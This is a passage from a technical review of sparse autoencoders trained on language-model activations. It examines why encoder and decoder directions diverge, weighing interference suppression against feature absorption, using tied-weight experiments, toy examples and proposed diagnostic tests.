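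Cosines in Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, were well below those in Gemma Scope. The two collections differ in both the model and the SAE training, so either or both could explain the lower cosines. Liu and Deng also found that, in Llama's early layers, encoder directions often matched recognisable groups of input tokens, while decoder directions rarely matched groups of output tokens. Because Llama uses different weights for input and output tokens, a latent with identical encoder and decoder directions could show the same contrast, so this finding does not measure the encoder–decoder gap.

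Zhang and Wang reported median angles of 24 to 50 degrees between encoder and decoder directions across collections of SAEs, including the Pythia and Gemma checkpoints of SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAE designs. They attributed the gap to sparsity. Activations cluster around their mean, so an encoder direction close to the mean would make its latent fire on nearly every input. On this view, sparsity pushes encoder directions away from the mean, while decoder directions are free to represent content.

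Their own measurements suggest that this effect is too small to explain the gap. Median angles from the mean activation were 88 to 93 degrees for encoder directions and 90 to 94 degrees for decoder directions. If a latent's two directions differed only in how much of the mean they contained, angles of 88 and 94 degrees would put them just 6 degrees apart. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular to the mean, so angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence that sparsity moved the encoder. Individual latents could still differ from these medians. We can check this by removing the mean direction from w_i and d_i and recalculating the cosine.

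### Different encoders with the same cosine

Suppose French points along (1, 0, 0) and Spanish along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The three encoder directions below each have a dot product of 1 with the French direction and a cosine of 0.8 with French's decoder direction.

| Encoder direction for French | Cosine | Reading on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0.75) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0.75, 0) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

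Tilting the encoder direction away from Spanish removes the interference, tilting into the unused third dimension leaves it unchanged, and tilting towards Spanish doubles it. A histogram of cosines would look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart we need to know which other latents each encoder direction tilts away from.

### Predicting each latent's cosine

The formula √(1 − R_i²) gives a prediction for every latent, which we can compare with the measured cosine. The calculation has to use the sets of latents that actually fire together:

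1. Run the SAE on a large sample of text and choose, say, 100 inputs on which latent i fires.
2. For each input, collect the decoder directions of all active latents and invert their Gram matrix.
3. Take the diagonal entry g for latent i. Since g = 1/(1 − R_i²), the predicted cosine is 1/√g.
4. Average the predictions over the inputs and plot the result against c_i.

Using the whole dictionary instead of the active sets would make the test uninformative. When latents outnumber dimensions, the other decoder directions normally span the entire space, so R_i² is 1 and the predicted cosine is 0 for every latent, regardless of its encoder.

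The same problem arises if too many latents fire at once. Zhang and Wang reported the median number of active latents divided by the number of dimensions. The table shows the cosine expected under exact cancellation if the active decoder directions were random.

| SAE design | Active latents as a share of dimensions | Predicted cosine from chance overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5% | 0.97 |
| TopK | 7% | 0.96 |
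| JumpReLU | 53% | 0.69 |
| Gated | 127% | 0 |

For the BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, a low predicted cosine would require latents that overlap more than chance. For the JumpReLU SAEs, chance overlap alone predicts a cosine as low as 0.69. The test is uninformative for a typical Gated SAE in this benchmark because its active latents outnumber the dimensions. Repeating the calculation with random sets of the same number of latents would be a useful control. If the real active sets predict the measured cosines no better than the random sets do, then knowing which latents fire together does not help explain those cosines.

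Each latent has only one encoder direction while its active sets vary, so there is also a choice between averaging the cosines and averaging the dual directions. Suppose French appears with Spanish half the time and with legal language, which does not overlap with it, the other half. The dual directions are (1, −0.75) and (1, 0), and their cosines with French average 0.90. The average of the two vectors is (1, −0.375), whose cosine with French is 0.94, so it is worth calculating both averages.

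The average dual direction allows a more demanding test than the cosine. We scale the encoder direction and the average dual direction so that each has a dot product of 1 with d_i, then subtract d_i from each. This leaves the actual and predicted tilts away from d_i, and we compute the cosine between them. In 768 dimensions, unrelated tilts would have a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.04, so even a value of 0.3 would show that the encoder tilts partly in the predicted direction. A tilt in the right direction but smaller than predicted could be due to noise.

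Both versions use only inputs where latent i fires, so they miss cases where an overlapping feature is present and latent i should not fire. To cover these cases, we can choose inputs where an overlapping latent j fires strongly and compare latent i's readings along d_i and w_i, with w_i again scaled to read 1 on d_i. We should not also require latent i to be inactive, because that would favour low readings along w_i even if the tilt were random.

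### Comparing cross-gains with overlaps

As another check, we divide the cross-gain w_i · d_j by w_i · d_i for each pair of latents and compare the result with the overlap d_i · d_j. If the encoder cancels interference exactly, this ratio should be zero for latents that fire together. Costa and Tolooshams found cross-gains close to zero for such pairs in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M.

Most overlaps in a large dictionary are already near zero, so most cross-gains would be near zero even without cancellation. The informative pairs are those with substantial overlaps, perhaps above 0.2. For these pairs, we can fit a line that predicts the cross-gain from the overlap. A slope of 1 means the encoder lets through as much interference as plain projection onto the decoder direction, and a slope of 0 means it cancels all of it.

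Unlike the cosine, this comparison can distinguish cancellation from a random tilt. Suppose each encoder direction is its decoder direction plus a random perpendicular vector large enough to lower the cosine to 0.5. In 768 dimensions, the random vectors scatter the cross-gains by about 0.06 around the overlaps, but the slope stays at 1. An encoder that cancels interference from its neighbours could have the same cosine but a slope near 0.

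We should fit the line separately for pairs that often fire together and pairs that rarely do, with the two groups matched on overlap. Similar slopes would suggest that overlap alone determines the cancellation. A lower slope for pairs that often fire together would be consistent with both Costa and Tolooshams' narrower prediction and the effect of noise, which makes cancelling rare features less worthwhile. We can measure how much a pair fires together by averaging the product of the two activations over all inputs, which reflects both frequency and strength.

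One can also compare the encoder directions of different latents. Zhang and Wang searched for pairs of latents that had a decoder cosine of at least 0.70 and an encoder cosine of at most 0.40, and that rarely fired together. One such pair came from a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents trained on Pythia-160M. The latents' decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely to come next. Their encoder directions had a cosine of 0.21, and the latents fired in different contexts, one apparently after articles and the other after possessives.

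If these two latents only had to cancel each other, exact cancellation would give their encoder directions a cosine of −0.74. The actual cosine is 0.21, so the directions are separated, but much less than exact cancellation would make them. The two latents might also represent a single feature that the SAE has split between two contexts, in which case there would be no second feature to cancel. The search selected pairs with separated encoder directions and few shared firings. Such pairs made up only 2.6 to 3.8 percent of those with a decoder cosine of at least 0.70, depending on how many latents were active. Because the search required few shared firings, these percentages do not measure how often encoder directions separate among overlapping latents in general.

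## Testing the cause by tying and untying the weights

Measurements on one trained SAE can show that its encoder directions tilt away from overlapping latents, but not that interference caused the tilt. A third factor, such as how often latents fire, could affect both the overlaps and the encoder directions. A stronger test is to retrain the SAE with tied weights, which force each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same. If separate directions suppress interference, tying them should either leave more interference in the latents' readings or make another part of the SAE compensate.

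Costa and Tolooshams ran this test on a language model in 2026. Untied encoders did suppress interference between latents that fire together, but SAEs with tied directions reconstructed the activations almost as well.

### Five encoders for the same activations

The experiment used activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 40 active on each token (45 for JumpReLU). It trained on 200 million tokens, and Costa and Tolooshams evaluated it on 2 million others.

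They used four SAE designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the input on its own. For each design, they trained five versions of the encoder:

- Tied: w_i equals d_i, with length 1 and no bias.
- Tied with bias: each latent also learns a bias.
- Tied with gain: w_i still points along d_i but can have any length.
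- Tied with gain and bias.
- Untied: w_i can have any direction and length, but there is no bias.

Every encoder started with w_i equal to d_i, so any gap between the two directions in the untied SAEs arose during training. Training also updated the decoder in all five versions, so the decoder directions could adapt to each kind of encoder.

### How the latents changed

In the tied SAEs, latents that were often strongly active together ended up with decoder directions that were nearly orthogonal or had negative overlaps. These directions had thus moved to reduce the interference that the encoder could not cancel.

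The average squared overlap across all pairs still rose during training, so the dictionary as a whole did not become more orthogonal. The average squared effective interference, however, fell after an early peak. Overlap can rise while interference falls because training mainly pushes apart pairs that fire together, and most pairs rarely do. If all latents fired equally often, a given pair would be active together on about 6 tokens in a million.

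When the tied encoder had a bias or an adjustable length, some pairs of latents that often fired together kept positive overlaps. The learned biases closely matched the values needed to subtract each latent's average cross-talk, and the learned gains tracked their predicted values.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. In a tied SAE with a bias, the balance identity makes the predicted and learned biases differ by the average residual coupling, which is the encoder's average response to whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A close match therefore shows that residual coupling was small on average, so little of the average cross-talk had turned into reconstruction error. The mean size of the difference was 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.11 to 0.14 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU.

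The untied SAEs give the most direct support for the interference account. Pairs that were often strongly active together tended to have positive decoder overlaps, yet their cross-gains stayed close to zero. A random tilt would have left the cross-gains positive on average. Costa and Tolooshams consider the result consistent with approximate dual directions, but note that it does not show exact cancellation in every active set.

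The comparison also complicates the usual account, in which features overlap and the encoder adapts to the overlap. All five versions received the same activations, but the decoder directions of co-active latents overlapped more when the encoder was untied. Untying the encoder therefore allowed overlaps that training would otherwise have reduced, so some of the interference that an untied encoder suppresses would not arise with a tied one.

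The average squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of each latent's own contribution and the effective interference that these overlaps produce between pairs of latents. In the untied SAEs, positive and negative interference, added in absolute value, came to roughly 40 to 50 percent of that squared length. Positive interference exceeded negative by 15 to 25 percent of the squared length. In the tied SAEs without bias or gain, positive and negative interference largely cancelled.

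We cannot tell from the experiment which decoder is closer to the model's own features. In the earlier example, a tied SAE could reconstruct every mixture of French and Spanish by moving its French decoder direction away from the true one. The greater overlap in untied SAEs might arise because they represent overlapping features more faithfully, or because they divide the activations into overlapping parts for some other reason.

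### How much reconstruction improved

The table gives the share of the activations' variance that each SAE failed to reconstruct, followed by two comparisons with the untied version.

| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| Tied with bias | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.091 | 0.086 |
| Tied with gain | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Tied with gain and bias | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
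| Untied, no bias | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| Share of untying's benefit that gain and bias recover | 94% | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| Dead latents when untied | 0.5% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 17.6% |

For TopK, untying the weights lowered the unexplained variance by 0.035, from 0.118 to 0.083. Adding a gain and a bias to the tied encoder lowered it by 0.033, about 94 percent of the reduction from untying. Because the published values have only three decimal places, the true share could be from 91 to 97 percent. A bias alone achieved 91 percent of the reduction and a gain alone 77 percent. These add up to far more than 100 percent, so the bias and gain must largely correct the same error.

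The fairest test of direction alone compares the untied encoder with the tied encoder that has a gain. Both can change length and neither has a bias, so they differ only in whether the encoder can point in a different direction from the decoder. Allowing different directions lowered the unexplained variance by 0.004 for JumpReLU and 0.008 for the other designs, which is 20 to 24 percent of the total benefit of untying. Separate directions therefore help when there is no bias, but a bias can provide most of the same benefit.

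The experiment did not include an untied encoder with a bias, the usual design in published SAEs. If adding a bias to the untied TopK encoder lowered its unexplained variance to, say, 0.080, the tied encoder with gain and bias would recover 87 percent of the benefit instead of 94. The table shows how well bias and gain can substitute for separate directions, but not how much separate directions would add in an SAE that already has a bias.

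The measured benefit of untying also depends on the tied baseline. Chanin and colleagues define a tied SAE with a separate encoder bias, like the tied encoder with bias in this experiment. The untied TopK encoder left 0.083 of the variance unexplained, only slightly less than the 0.086 for that baseline. This small difference is consistent with the finding of Cunningham and colleagues (2023) that tying the weights did not hurt performance on the residual stream.

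### Why a bias can replace most of the tilt

In the French and Spanish example, a bias worked poorly because the interference came from one feature whose strength varied. With 40 active latents, each one receives interference from the other 39, and the total can be more predictable than the interference from any single latent.

Suppose each of the other 39 latents contributes 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the contributions vary independently. Their total averages 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Subtracting that average removes 86 percent of the mean squared cross-talk. With only one other latent, it would remove 14 percent.

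In this invented example, a constant correction works well even though different latents are active on each token. It would work less well for a latent with one strongly overlapping neighbour that is active only some of the time. Separate directions could therefore help a few latents a lot even if the average benefit is small. But it would be difficult to compare the activation errors of individual latents in the tied and untied SAEs, because the two SAEs learn different dictionaries.

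Tied and untied encoders may also differ in how well they detect features, even when the difference in reconstruction is small. As the three-feature example showed, an encoder can reconstruct an input better while reading its features less accurately. Costa and Tolooshams warn that effective interference does not measure how good the latents are, and they did not test whether tied or untied latents fired on the right inputs.

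All four designs can also reject weak readings without turning the encoder direction away from the decoder direction, whereas a plain ReLU SAE can only use its bias to do this. The experiment may therefore understate how much separate directions help in the ReLU SAEs for which Bricken and colleagues first proposed the explanation.

### How far the results can be trusted

Costa and Tolooshams used three random seeds to track overlap and effective interference during training, but only one for the other experiments. Differences of 0.001 or 0.002 in unexplained variance could therefore be due to chance. The larger differences are more convincing because they occur in all four designs.

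SAEs trained with different seeds also learned quite different dictionaries. When Costa and Tolooshams matched each decoder direction with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.55 for TopK and 0.71 for JumpReLU. The overall patterns of overlap and effective interference were still stable across the three seeds.

Dead latents make the reconstruction comparison harder to interpret. The untied JumpReLU SAE reconstructed slightly better than the tied version with gain and bias, even though about 2,900 of its latents never fired on the evaluation tokens, compared with about 150 in the tied version. If untied SAEs kept all their latents in use, separate encoder and decoder directions might show a larger advantage.

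The predictions also assume that the activations are optimal for each active set. Costa and Tolooshams found that the SAEs came closer to this condition during training but never fully met it.

The patterns recurred in other settings. In SAEs with 1,000 latents trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, effective interference was lowest when the weights were tied and higher when the encoder was less constrained. Public SAEBench checkpoints for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B generally had even higher effective interference than the untied SAEs in the main experiment. But these checkpoints are all untied, so they don't test what would happen if the encoder could not tilt.

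### Gated SAEs and shared encoder directions

An earlier paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), tested a different kind of sharing, between two parts of the encoder. It introduced an SAE whose encoder has a gating path, which determines whether a latent fires, and a magnitude path, which determines how strongly. For each latent, both paths use the same encoder direction, but each has its own scale and bias. The shared direction remains separate from the decoder direction.

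Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with separate encoder directions for detecting a feature and measuring its strength. It performed slightly worse than with shared directions, so one encoder direction per latent was enough for both tasks in that SAE. Separate directions could have helped, because the best directions for the two tasks can differ when there are more features than dimensions. For example, detecting French requires ignoring Spanish when it appears alone, while measuring the strength of French requires subtracting Spanish when both appear.

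In another experiment, they froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained standard SAE and learned new scales and biases for estimating the strengths of active latents. This corrected the SAE's tendency to underestimate strengths but closed only a small part of the performance gap with the Gated SAE. They concluded that most of the Gated SAE's advantage came from learning better encoder and decoder directions.

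Costa and Tolooshams found that gain and bias had much larger effects, but in their experiment the decoder could adapt too. To measure how much separate encoder directions help a particular trained SAE, we can freeze its decoder, train two new encoders, and compare their reconstruction errors. One encoder has directions tied to the decoder, with a gain and a bias for each latent, and the other has free directions and a bias.

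### Other tied and partly tied SAEs

Some recent work still ties the weights to make SAEs easier to interpret. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tied them so that each latent would correspond to a single direction, accepting that reconstruction might suffer.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested a weaker constraint that fixes w_i · d_i at 1 and leaves the rest of the encoder direction free. For example, the French latent's encoder direction (1, −0.75) satisfies this constraint and still cancels interference from Spanish. The constraint prevents the encoder from responding weakly to its own decoder direction while still allowing it to suppress interference.

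The experiments used SAEs trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, mostly with ReLU encoders. At 16,384 latents, full tying reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse. The weaker constraint reduced dead latents and improved reconstruction compared with standard untied training. This fits the idea that it is useful to let the encoder direction differ from the decoder direction, but not to let the encoder respond weakly to its own decoder direction. Reconstruction may also have improved partly because more latents stayed in use. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20 percent were dead, compared with almost none under the weaker constraint.

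In public SAEs for three language models, Brzozowski and Chung found that w_i · d_i was close to 1 for many latents but close to 0 for a substantial share of the others. Interference suppression does not explain the values near 0, because a dual direction always has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction. A latent with a value near 0 barely responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Such latents can lower an SAE's average encoder–decoder cosine without helping to cancel interference.

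A penalty on the encoder weights is a gradual alternative to tying. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) starts with equal encoder and decoder directions and penalizes the size of the weights. If the decoder directions have fixed length, a squared penalty affects only the encoder.

For an encoder direction whose dot product with its own decoder direction is 1, this penalty grows with the tilt just as the noise variance did in the earlier derivation, so it also makes subtracting overlapping features less worthwhile. If interference suppression causes the tilt, increasing the penalty should raise the encoder-decoder cosines and move the cross-gains of overlapping latents back towards their overlaps. Training several SAEs with different penalty strengths would test this prediction by restricting the encoder in steps rather than all at once.

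Experiments in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that untied encoders could still be improved considerably. The paper compares an ordinary untied TopK SAE with tied SAEs whose decoder directions could use only some of the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's activations. With 64 active latents, the untied SAE had a relative reconstruction error of 0.34, versus 0.42 for a tied SAE whose decoder directions each used 200 dimensions. We cannot attribute this difference to tying alone, because the decoder restrictions also differed.

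A further comparison kept the trained decoders but replaced the encoders with a search that chose latents one at a time and recalculated all their strengths after each choice. The search lowered the error from 0.343 to 0.270 for the untied SAE and from 0.415 to 0.344 for the tied one. These improvements were almost equal, but the search should have helped the untied SAE less if separate encoder directions had already removed most of the avoidable error. The figures come from one seed and SAEs trained on only 200,000 distinct tokens, so the untied encoder might have improved further with longer training.

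## Separating interference suppression from feature absorption and other causes

An SAE latent for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a latent for that one word fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption and attributed it to the pressure for sparsity. Absorption tilts the general latent's encoder direction away from the specific feature but leaves its decoder direction unchanged, so it also produces an encoder–decoder gap. In the discussion of the 2024 blog post on toy models described earlier, its author used this to challenge the standard explanation. On this reading, the two directions differ because the SAE has become sparser by distorting the features, not because it detects them more accurately.

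### Absorption also produces dual directions

In a simple example, there are two orthogonal features, f_0 = (1, 0) for words starting with S and f_1 = (0, 1) for the word "short". Each has strength 1 when present, and f_1 never occurs without f_0. The activation vector is (1, 1) for "short", (1, 0) for other S words and (0, 0) for everything else. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs all of these perfectly if each latent's encoder and decoder directions both point along its feature. Both latents fire on "short", with a total activation of 2.

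The SAE in this table also reconstructs them perfectly:

| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder direction | Activation on other S words | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 1.41 |

Only one latent now fires on "short", and the total activation is 1.41 instead of 2, so L1 and L0 penalties both favour this solution. Latent 0 now means "starts with S, except for 'short'", and latent 1 writes the S direction as well as its own. Both latents have an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.71.

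These encoder directions are exactly the dual directions of the learned decoder directions. The decoder directions have an overlap of 0.71, so the dual of d_0 is (d_0 − 0.71 d_1)/(1 − 0.5) = (1, −1). Both cross-gains are zero, and the formula √(1 − R_i²), applied to the two decoder directions, predicts the encoder-decoder cosine of 0.71. Cross-gains of zero therefore don't distinguish interference suppression from absorption. The two differ in whether the decoder directions match the true features, and here latent 1's decoder direction does not.

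Costa and Tolooshams similarly acknowledge that absorption can change their measure of effective interference, that identifying absorption takes other evidence, and that their experiments do not single out one mechanism. The same problem affects training methods that push cross-gains towards zero. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises any encoder direction that is not orthogonal to other latents' decoder directions, to discourage redundant latents. The absorbed solution above would not incur this penalty.

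Absorption can also be partial. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe its extent with a number δ between 0 and 1. The encoder direction of latent 0 is f_0 − δf_1, and the decoder direction of latent 1 is f_1 + δf_0. They prove that reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the total activation on joint inputs is 2 − δ, which falls as δ increases. In their proof, latent 1's decoder direction grows longer as δ increases. With its length fixed at 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ increases.

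| δ | Total activation on "short" | Encoder–decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The cross-gains are zero in every row, so which row training favors depends only on the sparsity penalty. An L0 penalty is lowest in the last row, because both latents fire on "short" in the other two.

The activation vectors do not show which description is correct either. The same vectors could come from two features that overlap by 0.71 and never occur together, one along (1, 0) with strength 1 and the other along (0.71, 0.71) with strength 1.41. The SAE in the first table would then have the correct decoder directions, and its encoder directions would suppress real interference. To decide between the two descriptions, we need to know whether "short" has the property that latent 0 is supposed to detect.

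Variation in feature strengths can help distinguish these cases. If f_0 and f_1 vary independently, the vectors for "short" spread over a plane, and latent 1 alone cannot reconstruct them all. If "short" is instead a single overlapping feature, its vectors stay on one line however strong it is.

### Absorption in toy SAEs

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used the blog post's four orthogonal features. An untied SAE recovers these features when they fire independently. When feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, with their rates still at 5 and 25 percent, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for those two and represented the others correctly. At these rates, full absorption lowers the average total activation of the two latents only from 0.30 to 0.27, but it doesn't worsen reconstruction.

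They then let the strength of feature 0 vary slightly, which made the absorption partial:

| Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | Latent for feature 0 | Latent for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These activations fit the formula with δ = 0.78, which implies an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.79. The latent for feature 1 supplies a fixed amount of feature 0, and the latent for feature 0 fires weakly to add the rest. When feature 0 is weaker than 0.78, there is nothing to add, so its latent does not fire.

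An imperfect hierarchy weakens absorption further. In another run, feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5 percent of its firings. The latent for feature 0 then had an activation of 0.67 when both features were present at strength 1, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.33 and a cosine of about 0.95. In the blog post's version of this experiment, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 stopped the latent for feature 0 from firing when both features were present, so a stronger penalty can turn partial absorption into full absorption.

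Absorption does not require an L1 penalty. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also found it in a BatchTopK SAE limited to an average of two active latents per input and trained on 12 orthogonal features. Their firing rates imply that an average input contains 2.14 features. Full absorption would reduce the number of latents needed to 1.90, just within the limit of two. *Sparse but Wrong* showed that a limit below the true number of features per input can distort latents even without a hierarchy, so this run may overstate how readily TopK designs absorb features.

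### Why sparse dictionaries reject nested features

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that absorption does not depend on having an encoder. The analysis allows each input whatever non-negative activations minimise the L1 loss, and derives a condition that any pair of latents must meet at an optimum. To check it for latents i and j:

1. Take the activations of j on all inputs where i is off.
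2. Subtract the overall average activation of j, then divide by the size of the lowest value this gives on any input.
3. Check that −d_i · d_j lies between the smallest and largest of the results.

With one latent per true feature, the "short" latent is always off when the S latent is off, so the third step allows only the value −1. But the decoder directions are orthogonal, and this requires a value of 0, so this solution is not an optimum. For the absorbed solution at the toy firing rates, the allowed ranges are −1 to 4 and −1 to 19, and both contain the required value of −0.71.

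The training objective would therefore favor feature absorption in the same way if the SAE had no separate encoder directions and instead searched for the best activations for each input. A better inference method alone would not remove absorption. In a one-step encoder, the tilt of the encoder directions away from the decoder directions produces the absorbed activations.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and tended to involve nested latents. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The loss would remove nested latents on the training data whether or not the model has nested features, so their absence there does not show that the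 model has no such features.

Other kinds of merging lose information and so need a minimum penalty. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse SAEs that use one shared latent for a family of concepts, such as fruit, instead of separate latents for apple, banana and pear. With k members of the family active and a residual scale of α, the shared latent becomes cheaper under an L0 penalty when λ exceeds

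λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

At this value, having k − 1 fewer active latents lowers the loss by as much as a reconstruction error of kα² raises it. In synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15 percent of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings tested. Absorption in the "short" example has no such threshold, because it adds no reconstruction error.

### How much of the gap absorption could explain

The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent in it that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

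Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the probe direction was first removed from the latent's contribution. The model was therefore using the latent's S component, which is good evidence that the component represents the first letter and is not accidental overlap.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. But frequent absorption need not produce a large encoder–decoder gap. If one specific latent has an overlap of 0.12 with a general latent, cancelling that overlap lowers the cosine between the general latent's encoder and decoder directions only to 0.993. If the specific features are orthogonal to one another and to the general feature, lowering the cosine to 0.8 takes about 39 absorbed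 words with this overlap, and lowering it to 0.5 takes about 205.

A specific latent can also absorb several general features, such as a word's first letter, length and part of speech. Suppose these features are orthogonal to each other, the latent has an overlap of 0.12 with each, and its encoder responds only to what is specific to the word. The latent would need to absorb 25 general features to lower its encoder-decoder cosine to 0.8, or 52 to lower it to 0.5. Absorption could therefore account for typical published cosines only if it were very widespread or if the overlaps were usually much larger than 0.12.

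### Tying as a remedy

Tying the weights rules out the absorbed solution in the first table, because that solution needs different encoder and decoder directions for latent 0. A tied SAE recovered the true features in the toy experiment with four features. It also recovered them in the earlier case with ten overlapping features, but with some reconstruction error. Bereska and colleagues, citing Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, mention preventing absorption as another benefit of tying.

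Tying the encoder to the decoder protects less against absorption in TopK SAEs. Suppose k = 1 and the encoder directions equal the absorbed decoder directions, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). On other S words, the two readings are 1 and 0.71, so latent 0 fires. On "short", they are 1 and 1.41, so latent 1 fires. Both reconstructions are perfect, and absorption is complete even though each encoder–decoder cosine is 1. This solution works only when k is too small for both latents to fire on "short", because otherwise latent 0 would add too much of the S direction.

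Commenters on the blog post replied that untied weights make SAEs much sparser on real models and the resulting latents are mostly interpretable and useful. The post's author answered that some of a model's features, such as being a noun, may be active on many tokens, so the sparsest description may not be the right one.

Greater sparsity does not favour either account, because suppressing false readings and absorbing general features both reduce the number of active latents. Interpretable latents are weak evidence against absorption, since many studies judge interpretability from the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly. The S latent in Gemma would pass such a check, because "short" would not be among those inputs.

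### Tests for a trained SAE

The most direct test starts with a latent that seems to have a clear meaning. We rank the inputs on which it is inactive by their projection onto its decoder direction, then label whether each of the top 200 or so has the property that the latent seems to represent. The encoder's tilt away from the decoder direction is preventing false positives if these inputs lack the property, and causing false negatives if they have it.

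| Input | Reading along decoder | Reading along encoder | Has the property? | Cause of the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish novel, French latent | 0.6 | 0 | No | Interference suppression |
| "short", S latent | 1 | 0 | Yes | Absorption |

A bias, a threshold or the TopK limit can also keep a latent from firing. We should therefore count only inputs on which the latent would have fired with its decoder direction in place of its encoder direction, scaled to give the same reading on d_i as the encoder direction does. In a TopK SAE, this means replacing one latent's encoder direction at a time and checking whether that latent enters the top k.

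Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues automated part of this test for first letters. They trained a probe on the model's activations, found the main latents for each letter, and collected words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate any of the main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if another latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and had the largest effect on the model's spelling by a clear margin.

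This measure misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025) covers these cases by measuring how much of the feature's representation comes from absorbing latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar measure to families of concepts as well as letters. It counts absorption as full when the main latents are silent and one other latent accounts for at least 40 percent of the activation's projection onto the probe.

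None of these scores measures the encoder–decoder gap. One could test whether absorption contributes to the gap by plotting the cosine between each general latent's encoder and decoder directions against its absorption score. If absorption causes much of the gap, latents with more missed cases should have lower cosines, even among latents whose decoder directions overlap with others to a similar degree.

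We can also check whether a specific latent's decoder contains the general feature, which requires an estimate of the general feature's direction. Probe weights are a filter, so they may differ from that direction when features overlap. In a hierarchy, the difference between class averages can also be wrong, because it includes some of the specific feature. In the toy example, the average for S words is (1, 0.2) because one S word in five is "short". Leaving out "short" gives the correct direction, (1, 0). In practice, we should estimate the direction from examples that exclude the specific case being tested.

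Even a good decoder match is limited evidence that removing a latent will have a specific effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its target direction correlated at only 0.66 with how specific the effect of removing the latent was.

Another test is to retrain the SAE with several sparsity penalties. If cancellation among active latents causes the gap, a stronger penalty should raise the cosines between encoder and decoder directions, because fewer latents fire together and need cancelling. If absorption causes it, a stronger penalty should lower the cosines of general latents and make them miss more examples of their concepts. Decoder directions also change between runs, so it is best to compare latents for the same labelled concept.

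Retraining with tied weights tests the same prediction more directly. If the encoder's tilt away from the decoder was suppressing interference, the tied latent for words starting with S should fire on more words that don't start with S. If the tilt was causing absorption, the tied latent should fire on S words it had missed, such as "short". Precision and recall can show both effects, but reconstruction error would hide them.

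The differences must exceed the noise in the evaluation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated SAEBench evaluations of the same Gemma Scope SAE with five random seeds. With single-latent probes, two accuracies had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 lowered this threshold to 0.004. Training adds more variation, so each version of the SAE needs several training seeds. The audit did not cover the absorption score because that score diagnoses one failure rather than measuring overall quality.

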